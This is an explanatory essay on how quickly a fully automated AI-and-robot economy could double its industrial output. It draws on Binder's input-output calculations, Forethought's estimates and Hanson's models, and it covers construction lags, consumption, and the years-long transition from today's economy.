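# How fast AI could expand industry, and whether farmland would limit it

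## The question and the arithmetic of doubling

An industrial explosion is very fast growth in physical production once machines can build more machines without human labour. If AI could run factories, mines and power plants, and robots could do the manual work in them, industry could use its output to build more industry. This year's steel, motors and chips would go into next year's steelworks, motor plants and chip plants. A small group of researchers has tried to work out how fast such growth could go and what would stop it. They also ask when it would begin to need resources that people already use. The largest of these by area is farmland, which covers about a third of the world's land.

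### Labour as the brake

A rich country can build a second car factory in a year or two, but it cannot produce the people to work in it. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) argues that this shortage of workers has always limited physical production, because however cheap machines become, "you cannot manufacture new workers". (Damon Binder is a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.) The shortage explains why rich economies reinvest so little. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest only replaces worn-out machines and buildings. If they saved more, they could build more factories but would not have the workers to run them.

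The economist Robin Hanson approached this question through income in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). About two-thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages, and he calls human time and attention "the one permanent shortage in our entire economy". Even a marvellous new way of making things would do less than one might expect, because manufacturing is a small part of the economy, whereas a machine that could replace a worker would affect every industry at once. The number of such machines could also grow quickly, since a factory can build a robot far faster than people can raise and educate a child, and what one machine learns can be copied to the others in a software update.

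### Full automation as an assumption

The estimates mostly assume full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do every physical and mental task that production needs. The machines have to mine, smelt, weld and build without people, but they do not have to babysit or argue in court. Binder sets such jobs aside as irrelevant to the growth rate. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes machines in many factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. The machines can copy themselves only as a group, so no single robot has to be able to build another.

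Automation might stop slightly short of full, leaving people to do, say, one task in twenty. Binder argues that the workers freed from the other nineteen could move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before labour ran short. This requires the freed workers to be capable of the remaining task, which is likely if the task is pulling cables and less likely if it takes ten years to learn. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), had already tried a similar case in a standard growth model. In the model, machine workers cut the doubling time of world output from 16 years to 18 months. When he kept a fifth of labour's original share for jobs that only humans could do, the doubling time rose to only 27 months.

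None of this is a forecast of when, or whether, full automation will come. Binder writes that no one knows if AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best, and in his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder reads this as an implicit forecast that full automation will not happen. He allows that this may be right, "but it is a claim about technology rather than economics". That goes a little too far, because governments could also make a political decision to ban the machines. Binder doubts that a ban would hold, since any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbours. A reader who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth* (2026), Fin Moorhouse's interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give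 very little indication of how likely it is.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Write *g* for a steady growth rate per year. A quantity that starts at size *Q* has the size *Q* × e^(*gt*) after *t* years, where e is about 2.718. It has doubled once e^(*gt*) equals 2, so the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the growth rate:

doubling time = 0.69 / *g*

For slow growth, the doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth per year, which most people can work out in their head. The physicist Albert Bartlett used this rule in *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (1978). At 5% growth a year, it gives a doubling time of 14 years.

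| Growth rate *g* (per year) | Doubling time | Size after one year, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 7 years | 1.1 |
| 0.7 | about 1 year | 2 |
| 9 | about 4 weeks | about 8,000 |

A rate of 0.7 means 100% more after a year, rather than 70%, because the growth compounds continuously. Machines build new machines that go to work in the same year.

The world economy now doubles in about 15 years, according to the figures Hanson used in IEEE Spectrum, which is a rate of just under 0.05, half that of the table's top row. During the farming era, doubling took about 900 years. Estimates for a fully automated economy fall roughly at the middle row. The bottom row corresponds to the "days or weeks" that Forethought gives as an outer bound, based on how fast fruit flies and rats breed. Nobody expects a four-week doubling time to last, since two years of it would multiply industry about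 66 million times.

Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. Small differences in timing therefore lead to large differences in size. Binder points out that if two countries' industries double every year and one started two years earlier, that country has four times the production of the other.

### The last doubling

Bartlett imagined bacteria that double in number every minute. If one bacterium starts in a bottle at 11:00, the bottle is full at noon. It is half full at 11:59 and only 3% full at 11:55. He had in mind a letter to a newspaper in Boulder, Colorado, whose writer said population growth in the valley was no problem because there was still 15 times as much open land as people had built on. That is equivalent to the bottle at 11:56, when it is one-sixteenth full. If the bacteria found three more empty bottles, quadrupling their total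 space, all four would be full by 12:02.

The general rule is that the time left before growth reaches a limit equals the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings that still fit:

time left = doubling time × log₂(limit / present use)

An industry that occupies a thousandth of some resource and doubles every year will occupy all of it in ten years. It occupies 3% after five years and half after nine, then takes the other half in the tenth. If the resource were ten times larger, the industry could keep growing for another 3.3 years. At the present doubling time of 15 years, the same tenfold increase would add 50 years. A reserve that looks ample to people used to ordinary growth may therefore delay the limit very little under fast growth.

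The bottle analogy applies directly to land, because a factory keeps occupying its site. Industry uses up oil and ore, but the result is the same, since it consumes about as much in each doubling time as in all earlier history. If consumption in successive doubling times is 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, the total is 15, and consumption in the next doubling time is 16.

If an estimate of a deposit's size is wrong by a factor of two, the date of exhaustion moves by one doubling time, so the ten years in the example above become nine or eleven. If the doubling time is wrong by a factor of two, the entire wait halves or doubles, to five or twenty years. For setting a date, at least, it is more important to estimate the growth rate accurately than the size of the limit.

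Steady doubling is an idealisation. Growth would probably slow before industry reached the limit, as it turned to poorer ore and paid more for land, and in that case the rule gives too early a date. The date could also be too late if growth sped up. Forethought expects robots to get cheaper with experience, and guesses that the robot population's growth rate would double with every one to five doublings of the population.

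### Tonnes and watts rather than GDP

Binder deliberately avoids forecasting GDP, the obvious measure, because GDP adds up goods at their prices, and full automation would upset those prices. When machines make everything, including more machines, steel could become very cheap while a haircut from a human barber stayed expensive. If an economy produced a hundred times as much steel and only as many haircuts as before, that change would count as enormous growth at the old prices and modest growth at the new ones.

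The Stanford economist Phil Trammell makes a more basic objection in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, a 2025 podcast interview, where he says that real GDP "is not a quantity". He imagines a Mongol economy in which the only good is horses. An index of consumption should double when the number of horses doubles, so it grows without limit as the herd does. Yet no number of horses would give their owner what a middle-class American has today. Once new kinds of goods appear, a single number cannot sensibly rank the two economies, and decades of AI-driven invention would bring many new goods.

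Physical quantities avoid this problem, and the limits on industrial growth are measured in physical units, such as hectares of land, tonnes of copper and watts of heat. Physical quantities are also more directly related to a country's power. For example, the forces an army can field depend on how many shells and drones the country's factories make, whatever their price. Forethought also uses a physical measure, the time it takes the number of robots in the world to double, and estimates that the most recent doubling took six years.

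The calculation does not avoid prices entirely, because Binder works from the US government's input-output tables, which record in dollars what each industry buys from every other. He argues that the entries are detailed enough to follow the underlying kilowatt-hours and tonnes closely. That seems reasonable for a growth rate, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* also warns readers not to take the dollar shares of its sectors too literally, since relative prices would shift as the economy changed.

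Prices also make it easy to confuse how soon a robot pays for itself with how soon the number of robots doubles. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks, but the number of robots could not necessarily double that fast. The wage reflects the scarcity of workers, and the $30,000 is the price of a robot from a factory that already exists. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, the researcher Carl Shulman said the physically relevant measure is how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce another equal set. Owners normally spread the cost of a factory over about ten years. If everything has to double in one year, nearly all of that cost falls on one year's production, so the capital cost rises about tenfold. Shulman thought that cheaper design and larger scale could offset this, and still expected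 doubling in under a year.

One commenter on Binder's series doubted that people would want so much output, asking who would be "buying a car every other day", and suggested that human appetite should cap growth for as long as humans stay in control. Part of the reply is that a fast-growing economy mostly makes machinery, materials and power plants for owners who want more capacity, and few cars for consumers. Consumer demand would also take a while to satisfy. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would need more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. Past that point, something else has to drive growth. Another commenter proposed arms races, and the first answered that these were special scenarios, not a normal extension of current economics. That is a fair answer, but it concerns whether people would choose such growth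 and doesn't change how fast growth could be.

### Where the question came from

The mathematics dates from 1932, when John von Neumann first read *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) at Princeton. He described an economy that produces its goods "from each other", in which workers get the necessities of life and everything else goes back into production. He proved that the available techniques determine a single rate at which the whole economy can expand, now known as the von Neumann growth rate. His proof assumed that "the natural factors of production, including labour" could grow without limit. That is plainly false of labour when people do the work. Full automation would make it roughly true of labour but not of land, so a growth rate calculated this way does not account for limits on land.

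Hanson's 2001 model added machine workers. Shulman presented the question to a wider audience in 2023 and again in 2024, in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. There he argued that growth would come to depend on how quickly the machine economy could copy all its parts, rather than on the number of people. Forethought's note followed in May 2025. Binder's series and essay, both from 2026, applied von Neumann's method to production data for about 400 American industries.

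The answers cluster around a year, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting one of its two methods, so its estimates and Binder's are not fully independent. Hanson worked independently, but his 18 months come from a different mechanism. He assumed that doubling every input less than doubles output, and that the price of computers halves every two years. If computer prices stay constant in his equation, growth drops back to about 4% a year, much the same as without machine workers. Binder holds technology constant and still gets a doubling time of about a year, because in his calculation, as in von Neumann's, twice the machines and materials yield twice the output.

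## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

If twice the machines and materials yield twice the output, the speed of growth depends on how much machinery it takes to make machinery. Governments already collect the figures needed to calculate this. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. Binder recounts that in 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could mobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

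The tables of purchases show, for example, how much electricity and ore go into aluminium. Calculating a growth rate also requires data on the machines and buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out.

### An economy with two industries

A hypothetical economy consists only of steelworks and machine shops, where robots do all the work and count as machines. Each machine contains 2 tonnes of steel. A machine in a steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year, and three machines in a machine shop make four new machines a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

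Suppose the economy has 1,250 machines, with 500 in the steelworks and 750 in the machine shops. The steelworks make 2,000 tonnes of steel a year, which is exactly enough for the 1,000 machines the shops can build. Of these, 125 replace worn-out machines and 875 are additions. The economy therefore grows at 875 / 1,250, or 0.7 per year, and doubles in about a year. Both industries grow at the same rate, so next year's economy is a larger copy of this year's.

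Growth depends on how the machines are split between the two industries. With 625 machines in each, the shops could build only 833 machines, some steel would go unused, and growth would fall to 0.57. Too few machines in the steelworks would also slow growth, because the shops would run short of steel. The von Neumann growth rate is the rate at the best split, when the economy reinvests everything it makes.

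Counting the machines needed to build one machine a year gives the same answer more quickly. It takes three-quarters of a machine in the shop and half a machine in the steelworks, which supplies the 2 tonnes of steel. That is 1.25 machines in all, so the stock can produce 1 / 1.25, or 80%, of its own size each year. Subtracting the 10% that wears out leaves growth of 70% a year. If every machine worked twice as many hours and still lasted ten years, the stock could produce 160% of its own size each year, and growth would be 150%. Growth more than doubles because output doubles while wear stays at 10%.

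### The general condition

With more industries, the same accounting has to balance for every good at once. The output of each good must cover what other industries use up, what replaces worn-out capital and what goes into new capital. In symbols:

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B* (d*x*/d*t*)

Here *x* is the list of every industry's yearly output. The table *A* gives the amount of each good that an industry uses up per unit of its output. *B* gives the stock of each good that it must hold as capital per unit of yearly output, and *D* the amount it needs each year for replacements. If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then d*x*/d*t* equals *gx*, and the condition becomes:

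(*I* − *A* − *D*) *v* = *g* *B* *v*

The list *v* gives the relative sizes of the industries, and *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. The left side is what remains of each good after current use and replacement. The right side is what the economy needs to expand every industry at the rate *g*. This is an eigenvalue problem, and the Perron-Frobenius theorem guarantees a single highest growth rate and a single mix of industries that can sustain it. In the small example, *v* is 2 tonnes of steel to every machine and *g* is 0.7.

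The real tables are in dollars, but this does not affect *g*. If the price of steel doubled, every steel entry would change just as it would if steel were measured in half-tonnes instead of tonnes. However, *g* does depend on how goods are grouped, because an industry's average inputs may differ from the inputs for the particular goods that a growing economy would buy.

For *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder used the 2017 American tables, the most recent detailed set, with 398 sectors. The capital figures cover only about 70 industries, so he gave each small sector the same capital per dollar of output as the larger industry it belongs to. Private equipment and structures came to about $27 trillion. Adding roads, water systems and public power companies, which industry also needs, brought the total to about $34 trillion. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and structures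 2–4%.

With free labour and plants running as they do now, the growth rate is 0.61 per year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. Binder repeated the calculation for 18 rich countries with a cruder set of 45 sectors. The growth rate was then 0.54 for the United States, 0.39 for Germany and 0.68 for France. He set aside much higher results for Ireland and the United Kingdom because of faults in the data, and the remaining countries averaged 0.54, so the result does not depend on anything peculiar to the United States. The calculation leaves out China, whose manufacturers added $4.7 trillion of value in 2024, compared with $2.9 trillion for American manufacturers, according to *U.S. Production*, a page from the US standards agency NIST.

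### Robots, computers and longer hours

Binder added two sectors to account for the cost of making and running the robots and computers. He assumed that a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees, since it can work day and night. The AI that controls it runs in a data centre. To work out how much computing the AI needs, he used the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, one server with eight AI chips can replace about 130 workers. The server costs $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply.

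Replacing one manual worker therefore takes about $7,500 worth of robots and $3,300 worth of computing. The United States has $34 trillion of capital for roughly 150 million workers, or more than $200,000 each, so paying for the robots and computers slows growth only slightly. With plants at wartime levels of use, it lowers the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.79. In the fastest-growing mix of industries, robot manufacturing is 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%. Construction is nearly a fifth, and machinery is 17%, up from 1% today.

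If both robots and computing cost ten times as much, growth falls to 0.46 and the doubling time rises from about 11 months to 18. Binder writes that such an increase "would not impact the growth rate significantly". That understates the loss of two-fifths of the growth rate, though the loss is small for a tenfold rise in cost. The computing needed could be as much as a hundred times the central estimate, because Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude. Binder expects it to be lower, because AI built for a particular task can use much less computing than a brain.

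The number of hours the plants run has a larger effect. Binder uses four levels of use, taken mostly from a Census Bureau survey of factories. At "full capacity", no machine stands idle during existing shifts. At the "emergency" level, plants run day and night, as in wartime, with stops for maintenance. The last column is a theoretical maximum with no stops. Binder expects a robot economy to operate somewhere between the emergency level and this maximum. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

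| Growth rate per year | As today | Full capacity | Emergency | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With robot and computing costs | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction lags | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With consumption | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

These figures assume that machines wear out with age, not use. If wear rose in proportion to output, the free-labour rates would fall by about 0.025 at emergency use and 0.09 at the maximum.

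The third row's adjustment for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels seems mild. Binder doubled the capital that mining and drilling need per unit of output. But his figures are only 0.50 for an economy that runs entirely on nuclear power and 0.45 for one that runs entirely on solar power with batteries, both at emergency use and even before construction lags. The 0.59 in the fourth row therefore applies to an economy that still burns fossil fuels or has found an energy source nearly as cheap.

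### Waiting for factories to open

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a factory or machine and getting its first output. Ordinary accounts include some of the cost of this wait, because investors want interest on money tied up in a half-built factory. At 5% interest, a two-year wait adds about 10% to the cost. In an economy that doubles every ten months, the same materials could have more than quadrupled in those two years if they had been put to productive use immediately.

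Suppose each new machine in the two-industry economy starts work half a year after it is built. The machines that start today were then built by a smaller economy, and the growth rate falls from 0.7 to a little over 0.5 a year. The faster an economy grows, the smaller it was half a year ago relative to its size today, so the same lag reduces growth more in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one.

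If there is only one kind of capital and it never wears out, the effect follows a simple equation. Let *r* be the growth rate without a lag and τ the lag in years. The actual growth rate *g* then satisfies:

*g* × e^(*g*τ) = *r*

With a lag of one year, an economy that could otherwise grow at 1 per year grows at 0.57. If its machines became ten times as productive, so that *r* was 10, it would grow at 1.75, only about three times as fast. At high growth rates, shortening the lag raises growth more than improving the machines does.

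In the fourth row, Binder assumes an average lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The average lag is about half the building time, because the last materials arrive shortly before the factory opens, so a six-month lag corresponds to a year of construction. Most factories now take one to two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car plant in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish most structures in three to six months.

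Growth would be far faster than anything in history even with long lags. If structures had an average lag of two years, as they would if each took four years to build, the emergency rate would drop from 0.79 to 0.49, and the economy would still double in about 17 months.

### What people consume

The first four rows of the table assume that industry reinvests everything it makes and that people get nothing. To allow for consumption, Binder used a model that economists often use for saving, named after Frank Ramsey, in which a planner weighs consumption now against consumption later. The best growth rate in this model is:

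growth rate = (maximum growth rate − ρ) / η

The discount rate ρ measures how much less the planner values each later year, partly because a disaster might prevent people from enjoying it. The number η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Setting ρ to 0.10 and η to 1.5 reproduces the last row of the table, and the economy then doubles in about 2.2 years at emergency use and 1.2 years at the maximum. Binder gives a range of about 1 to 2 for η. At emergency use, the economy doubles in about 1.4 years when η is 1 and 2.8 years when η is 2.

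Binder argues that competition would push saving up, since a country or company that reinvested less would soon be much smaller than its rivals. If two equal countries could both grow at 0.80, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce twice as much as the second after two years. But he estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months, as would the goods and services going to its people.

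Growth is roughly the maximum rate multiplied by the share of output, after replacements, that owners reinvest. We can use this to estimate how much growth would slow if there were too little demand for so much production. Physical output now doubles every few decades, according to Binder. With a maximum rate of 0.59 per year, industry would slow to a doubling time of 25 years only if owners reinvested about 5%. Rich countries reinvest about that share today, so if owners kept their present habits, automation alone would hardly speed up growth. But owners would have a strong reason to reinvest more, because a dollar invested at the maximum rate would become $1.80 after a year, while the typical return today is about 5%. If only a few owners did so, they would soon own most of industry.

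### Dropping the offices and bringing back old methods

Everything so far assumes that a robot economy would keep the production methods of 2017, including the offices, canteens and payroll departments. In a later part of the series, Binder calculated how much faster the economy could grow if owners changed these methods without inventing anything new. He also replaced the two average lags with separate lags for each industry, using the fastest demonstrated building times and allowing no time for permits. With the 2017 methods, these lags give a growth rate of 0.68 at emergency use, before accounting for more expensive mining.

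Removing what exists only for human workers raises the rate to 0.88. Most of the gain comes from removing office and commercial buildings. Binder also cut the cost of items such as factory buildings and trucks by 10%, because they would no longer need toilets or driver's cabs. He is more confident about this change than any of the others, and a factory without people probably would not need a human resources department.

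Better management adds less. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumed that AI could close a third of this gap, because the rest reflects things like location and pricing.

When growth is fast, it is also better to build cheaper machines that wear out sooner. An economy that doubles every year grows about a billionfold over 30 years, so a machine built to last that long is a negligible part of industry for nearly all of its useful life. Binder's estimates of how far engineers could trade durability for lower cost came from Anthropic's model Claude, which went through the main kinds of capital one at a time. He acknowledges that the estimates aren't based on empirical data.

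Robot labour would cost about 8% of present wages, so owners could also use more of it and fewer specialised machines. Together, the four changes bring the rate to 1.28 under moderate assumptions about durability.

If labour were free, the von Neumann growth rate of the 1947 US economy would be more than twice that of the 2017 economy. This is because much of the technical progress in between consisted of replacing workers with expensive machinery. Binder gives the example of a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and a 2017 mill with five workers and far more equipment. The newer mill is better when workers are expensive, but if robots are cheap, the older mill can produce more steel from the same amount of capital.

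To estimate the gain, Binder let a computer choose the best method for each good from the American tables of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors make goods similar enough to compare across the years. Choosing a method meant using all of that year's inputs, so an aluminium smelter from 1972 also had to use law firms from 1972. With only the goods he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes of metal, and without the offices, the growth rate was 1.12. With all 97 sectors, better management and less durable equipment, it was between 1.69 and 1.84.

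Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The slower end is much better supported, because a doubling time near four months depends on Claude's engineering estimates and on using inflation-adjusted prices to compare goods from different decades. Binder also did not recalculate the effects of mineral and fuel depletion for the new methods. At the level of consumption in the last row of the table, the doubling times would rise to roughly seven to fourteen months.

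### Two rougher estimates

Davidson and Hadshar made two simpler calculations in Forethought's research note. Their first divides the value of a factory by the value it adds in a year. A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year, and if it added half as much, it would need two. (The note prints this formula upside down, but the worked examples have it the right way round.)

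According to the note, American manufacturing produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. Both figures should be in trillions. The trade publication Opportimes (2026), citing the Commerce Department, gives manufacturing value added as $2.65 trillion for that year. The capital figure is harder to check directly, but $5.4 trillion would be a plausible 16% of the $33.7 trillion of private non-residential capital at the end of 2022 (*Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets*, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database). The error does not affect the result, which depends only on the ratio of the two figures.

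That ratio, about two years, is the time factories take to earn back their own value. If they reinvested continuously, they would double in 0.69 times as long, or about 1.4 years, ignoring wear. The note then adjusts for construction time and the cost of robots, which slow growth, and for running automated plants at night, which speeds it up. It also assumes that good AI management might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. The result is "roughly 1 year or less". The calculation counts only the capital inside factories, not the mines, power plants and roads that supply them. Binder's method includes these, which is its main advantage.

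The second calculation compares the cost of a robot with the wages it replaces. An American manual labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, under AI direction, might be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

The five-month payback time leaves out the cost of building new factories quickly, so Davidson and Hadshar use a longer doubling time. Building factories in a few weeks would be extremely expensive, if it were possible at all. Davidson and Hadshar think this cost becomes minor at a doubling time of about two years, and cheaper AI labour then lowers their estimate to about one year. They rightly give this method less weight than the first, since so much of the answer comes from the corrections.

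The initial doubling time is also less certain than "about a year" suggests. The main text of the note puts it "on the order of a year", but the appendix ends with "a few years" and gives the examples of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, which have each doubled in number about every two years. Those products could draw on existing industries for workers and materials. A whole economy could not, though it would have robots to do the work.

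### Fruit flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to set their outer bound of days or weeks for any technology. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days under ideal conditions, and rats take about six weeks.

One reader of Forethought's note asked why animals should set a limit at all, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. That is a fair point, but an industrial economy might also be slower than animals. Rats eat food that other organisms have already made from common elements, and they do not have to smelt copper or manufacture chips. Animals show that complicated things can copy themselves within weeks, but they are weak evidence of how fast an industrial economy could do it.

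The note also addresses the question by assuming that robots get cheaper with experience and so multiply faster. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 10¹⁴ robots as efficient as human bodies. People have built fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots so far, so there is room for a billionfold increase.

They start from a doubling time of one year and assume that robots get cheaper with scale at a slow, middling or fast pace. By the time robots reached the limit, they would double every few days on the slow assumption, every few hours on the middling one and in less than a second on the fast one. An industry that has to move ore cannot double in less than a second, so at least the fastest of these learning rates cannot hold over such a range. The authors also warn that factories and other equipment might improve more slowly than robots and limit how fast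 robots can multiply.

### Was labour the only brake?

Many economists expect far less from AI than Binder does. As an example, he cites a 2024 analysis by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that AI would add about 1% to American GDP over ten years. Binder objects that this estimate in effect assumes AI won't improve on its 2023 abilities for a decade. Economists who assume full automation get results much closer to Binder's. In a working paper revised in 2025, Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can copy themselves, would dramatically raise growth. They add that automating research would speed up this increase but might not be enough to cause it alone.

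Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* (2023) raises a more general doubt. It calls keeping a rich economy growing at about 3% a year a "herculean task", and finds much higher rates less plausible for that reason. In standard theory, growth is hard for rich countries because they already have plenty of machines for each worker and can get much richer only through new ideas. Binder replies that this theory assumes workers can't be manufactured. An economy that can build more workers could expand with the ideas it already has.

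His reply depends on labour being the main constraint on industry today. The input-output tables cannot show this, because they record what production uses, not what limits it. If labour were free, the American economy of 1947 could have doubled in well under a year. It has never grown nearly that fast. The shortage of workers is a good explanation, but there may be other causes. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the arguments on both sides, allows that additional bottlenecks may be shaping current growth. The full review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), concludes that high confidence in explosive growth is unwarranted, partly because the forecasts apply models far outside the conditions they were tested in.

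Binder's model also has this problem. Leontief predicted steel demand in an economy much like the one he had measured, but Binder applies the 2017 figures to an economy where machinery's share is sixteen times as large. The calculation is still strong evidence that factories could physically multiply at this speed. It is weaker evidence that they would, so the objection that Binder shows only a possibility is hard to dismiss.

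Tasks that machines cannot do might also slow growth. A reader of Forethought's note objected that it ignored Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If a twentieth of the work can't be sped up, the whole job can never go more than twenty times faster.

Binder also gets a factor of twenty, for an economy in which people still have to do one task in twenty, but his factor limits the size of industry, not its growth rate. At a doubling time of 1.2 years, industry would reach that limit in about five years. If people still had to do one task in five, industry would run short of workers after fivefold growth, in less than three years. From then on, it could expand only as fast as people found ways to automate the remaining tasks or do them with fewer workers. Binder expects people to solve this problem before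 industry reaches the twentyfold limit. That may be optimistic, because the remaining tasks would presumably be those that had proved hardest to automate.

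## How long the change from today's economy would take

If machines could do every task tomorrow, the American economy still could not immediately grow at its maximum rate, because it makes the wrong mix of things. Machinery, for example, would have to rise from 1% of output to 17%. Most of what the economy makes now is for consumers, such as restaurant meals, and cannot be used to expand industry. It would first have to use its few machine-tool factories, metalworks and power plants to build more of them. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimated how long this would take.

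### An automated sector inside the old economy

Binder begins with a simple model. Investors set up a group of fully automated factories that reinvest everything they make. The old economy stays at its present size and supplies them with a fixed share of GDP each year. If *K* is the automated sector's capital, *Y* the old economy's yearly output, *s* the share it supplies and *g* the maximum growth rate, then:

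d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *sY*

Starting from nothing, the automated sector has capital of (*sY*/*g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1) after *t* years. Total output has doubled once this sector produces as much as the old economy. If each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital, the time to the first doubling is:

*T* = (1/*g*) × ln(1 + *gk*/*s*)

Americans spend about 13% of GDP on structures, equipment and housing, and Binder takes this as a rough upper limit on what the old economy could supply. At that level of investment, output would double in about five years, compared with about twelve if investment were only 0.1% of GDP. (The formula gives roughly these figures if *g* is 0.6 and *k* is 3.) Cutting investment by a factor of 130 therefore adds only about seven years, because the automated sector soon grows mainly from its own output. Halving the share of GDP invested delays the first doubling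 by at most one doubling time at the maximum growth rate, or a little over a year.

The model assumes that the old economy can supply whatever the new factories need. This is too optimistic, because much of the 13% is housing, and house builders cannot quickly switch to making machine tools.

### Seventy-one industries

Binder's more detailed model divides the American economy into 71 sectors, because the full tables, with 398, made the calculation too slow. Each sector can produce only as much as its installed capital allows. An imaginary planner decides at every moment how much each sector makes and where new capital goes. Output has to cover materials, replacements for worn-out capital and today's level of consumption, and everything left over becomes new capital. Foreign trade continues unchanged.

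The planner also needs a goal, but the choice of goal has little effect on the results. The turnpike theorem, which dates from the 1950s, explains why. On a long journey, it is quicker to drive out of your way to reach the motorway. Similarly, a planner who eventually wants many shoes should first expand the whole economy in the mix that grows fastest, then switch to shoes near the end.

Sectors grow at very different speeds during the transition. The output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the United States makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which mostly supply electricity, are the slowest of the important sectors because they are already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Because all production uses energy, Binder treats utility output as the best single measure of the economy's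 size.

| Years until electricity output reaches | Twice today's | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants running as today | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With robot and computing costs, plants running as today | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| With robot and computing costs, plants running day and night | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

The cost of robots hardly changes the dates. Longer hours bring the dates forward a lot, because the scarce machine shops produce more before anyone builds anything new. In each row, the second doubling takes roughly half as long as the first, and the third takes 1.1 to 1.5 years, close to the doubling time at maximum growth.

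These are the fastest possible paths, since the planner knows the future and never builds the wrong factory. Real investors would sometimes build too many robot plants and too few power plants. Binder also points out that the model treats automated construction as mature from the first day, when builders would still be learning. On the other hand, the model starts from the present economy. By the time full automation arrived, industry would probably have shifted somewhat towards robots and other capital goods, which would shorten the change.

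### Construction lags and saving

The table above leaves out construction lags. Binder thinks realistic lags average 0.3 to 0.5 years across all capital. Including them raises the shortest time in the table from 2.4 years to about four.

The table also assumes a lot of patience. To keep consumption at today's level while output grows, the planner has to invest more than 60% of GDP by the second year and nearly 90% by the fourth. No real population would accept that for long. Binder therefore also set a limit on the share of GDP that goes into investment and let people consume the rest. With plants running day and night, the first doubling of electricity then takes this many years:

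| Limit on investment | No lag | Average lag of six months | Average lag of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of GDP | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% of GDP | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

Raising the limit above about 70% brings no further gain, because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster.

Binder thinks the first doubling would most plausibly take four to five years. With a limit of 50% and a six-month lag, the second takes another 2.3 years. In his essay, he rounds these figures to four years and then two. They depend on owners wanting to invest far more than they do now, since American private investment is about 18% of GDP. With a limit of 20%, the first doubling takes almost six years without any lag, and probably more than seven with a six-month lag.

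A one-year average lag adds about three years to the first doubling, so differences in construction speed between countries matter. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, estimate that with unlimited money a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. A two-year construction period means an average lag of about a year, as in the last column of the table. If two countries were otherwise alike and both invested 50% of GDP, the one with a six-month lag would reach its first doubling a year and a half before the one with a one-year lag. It would then be growing fast enough to get a good part of the way through its second doubling before the other country finished its first.

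### Tearing down what already exists

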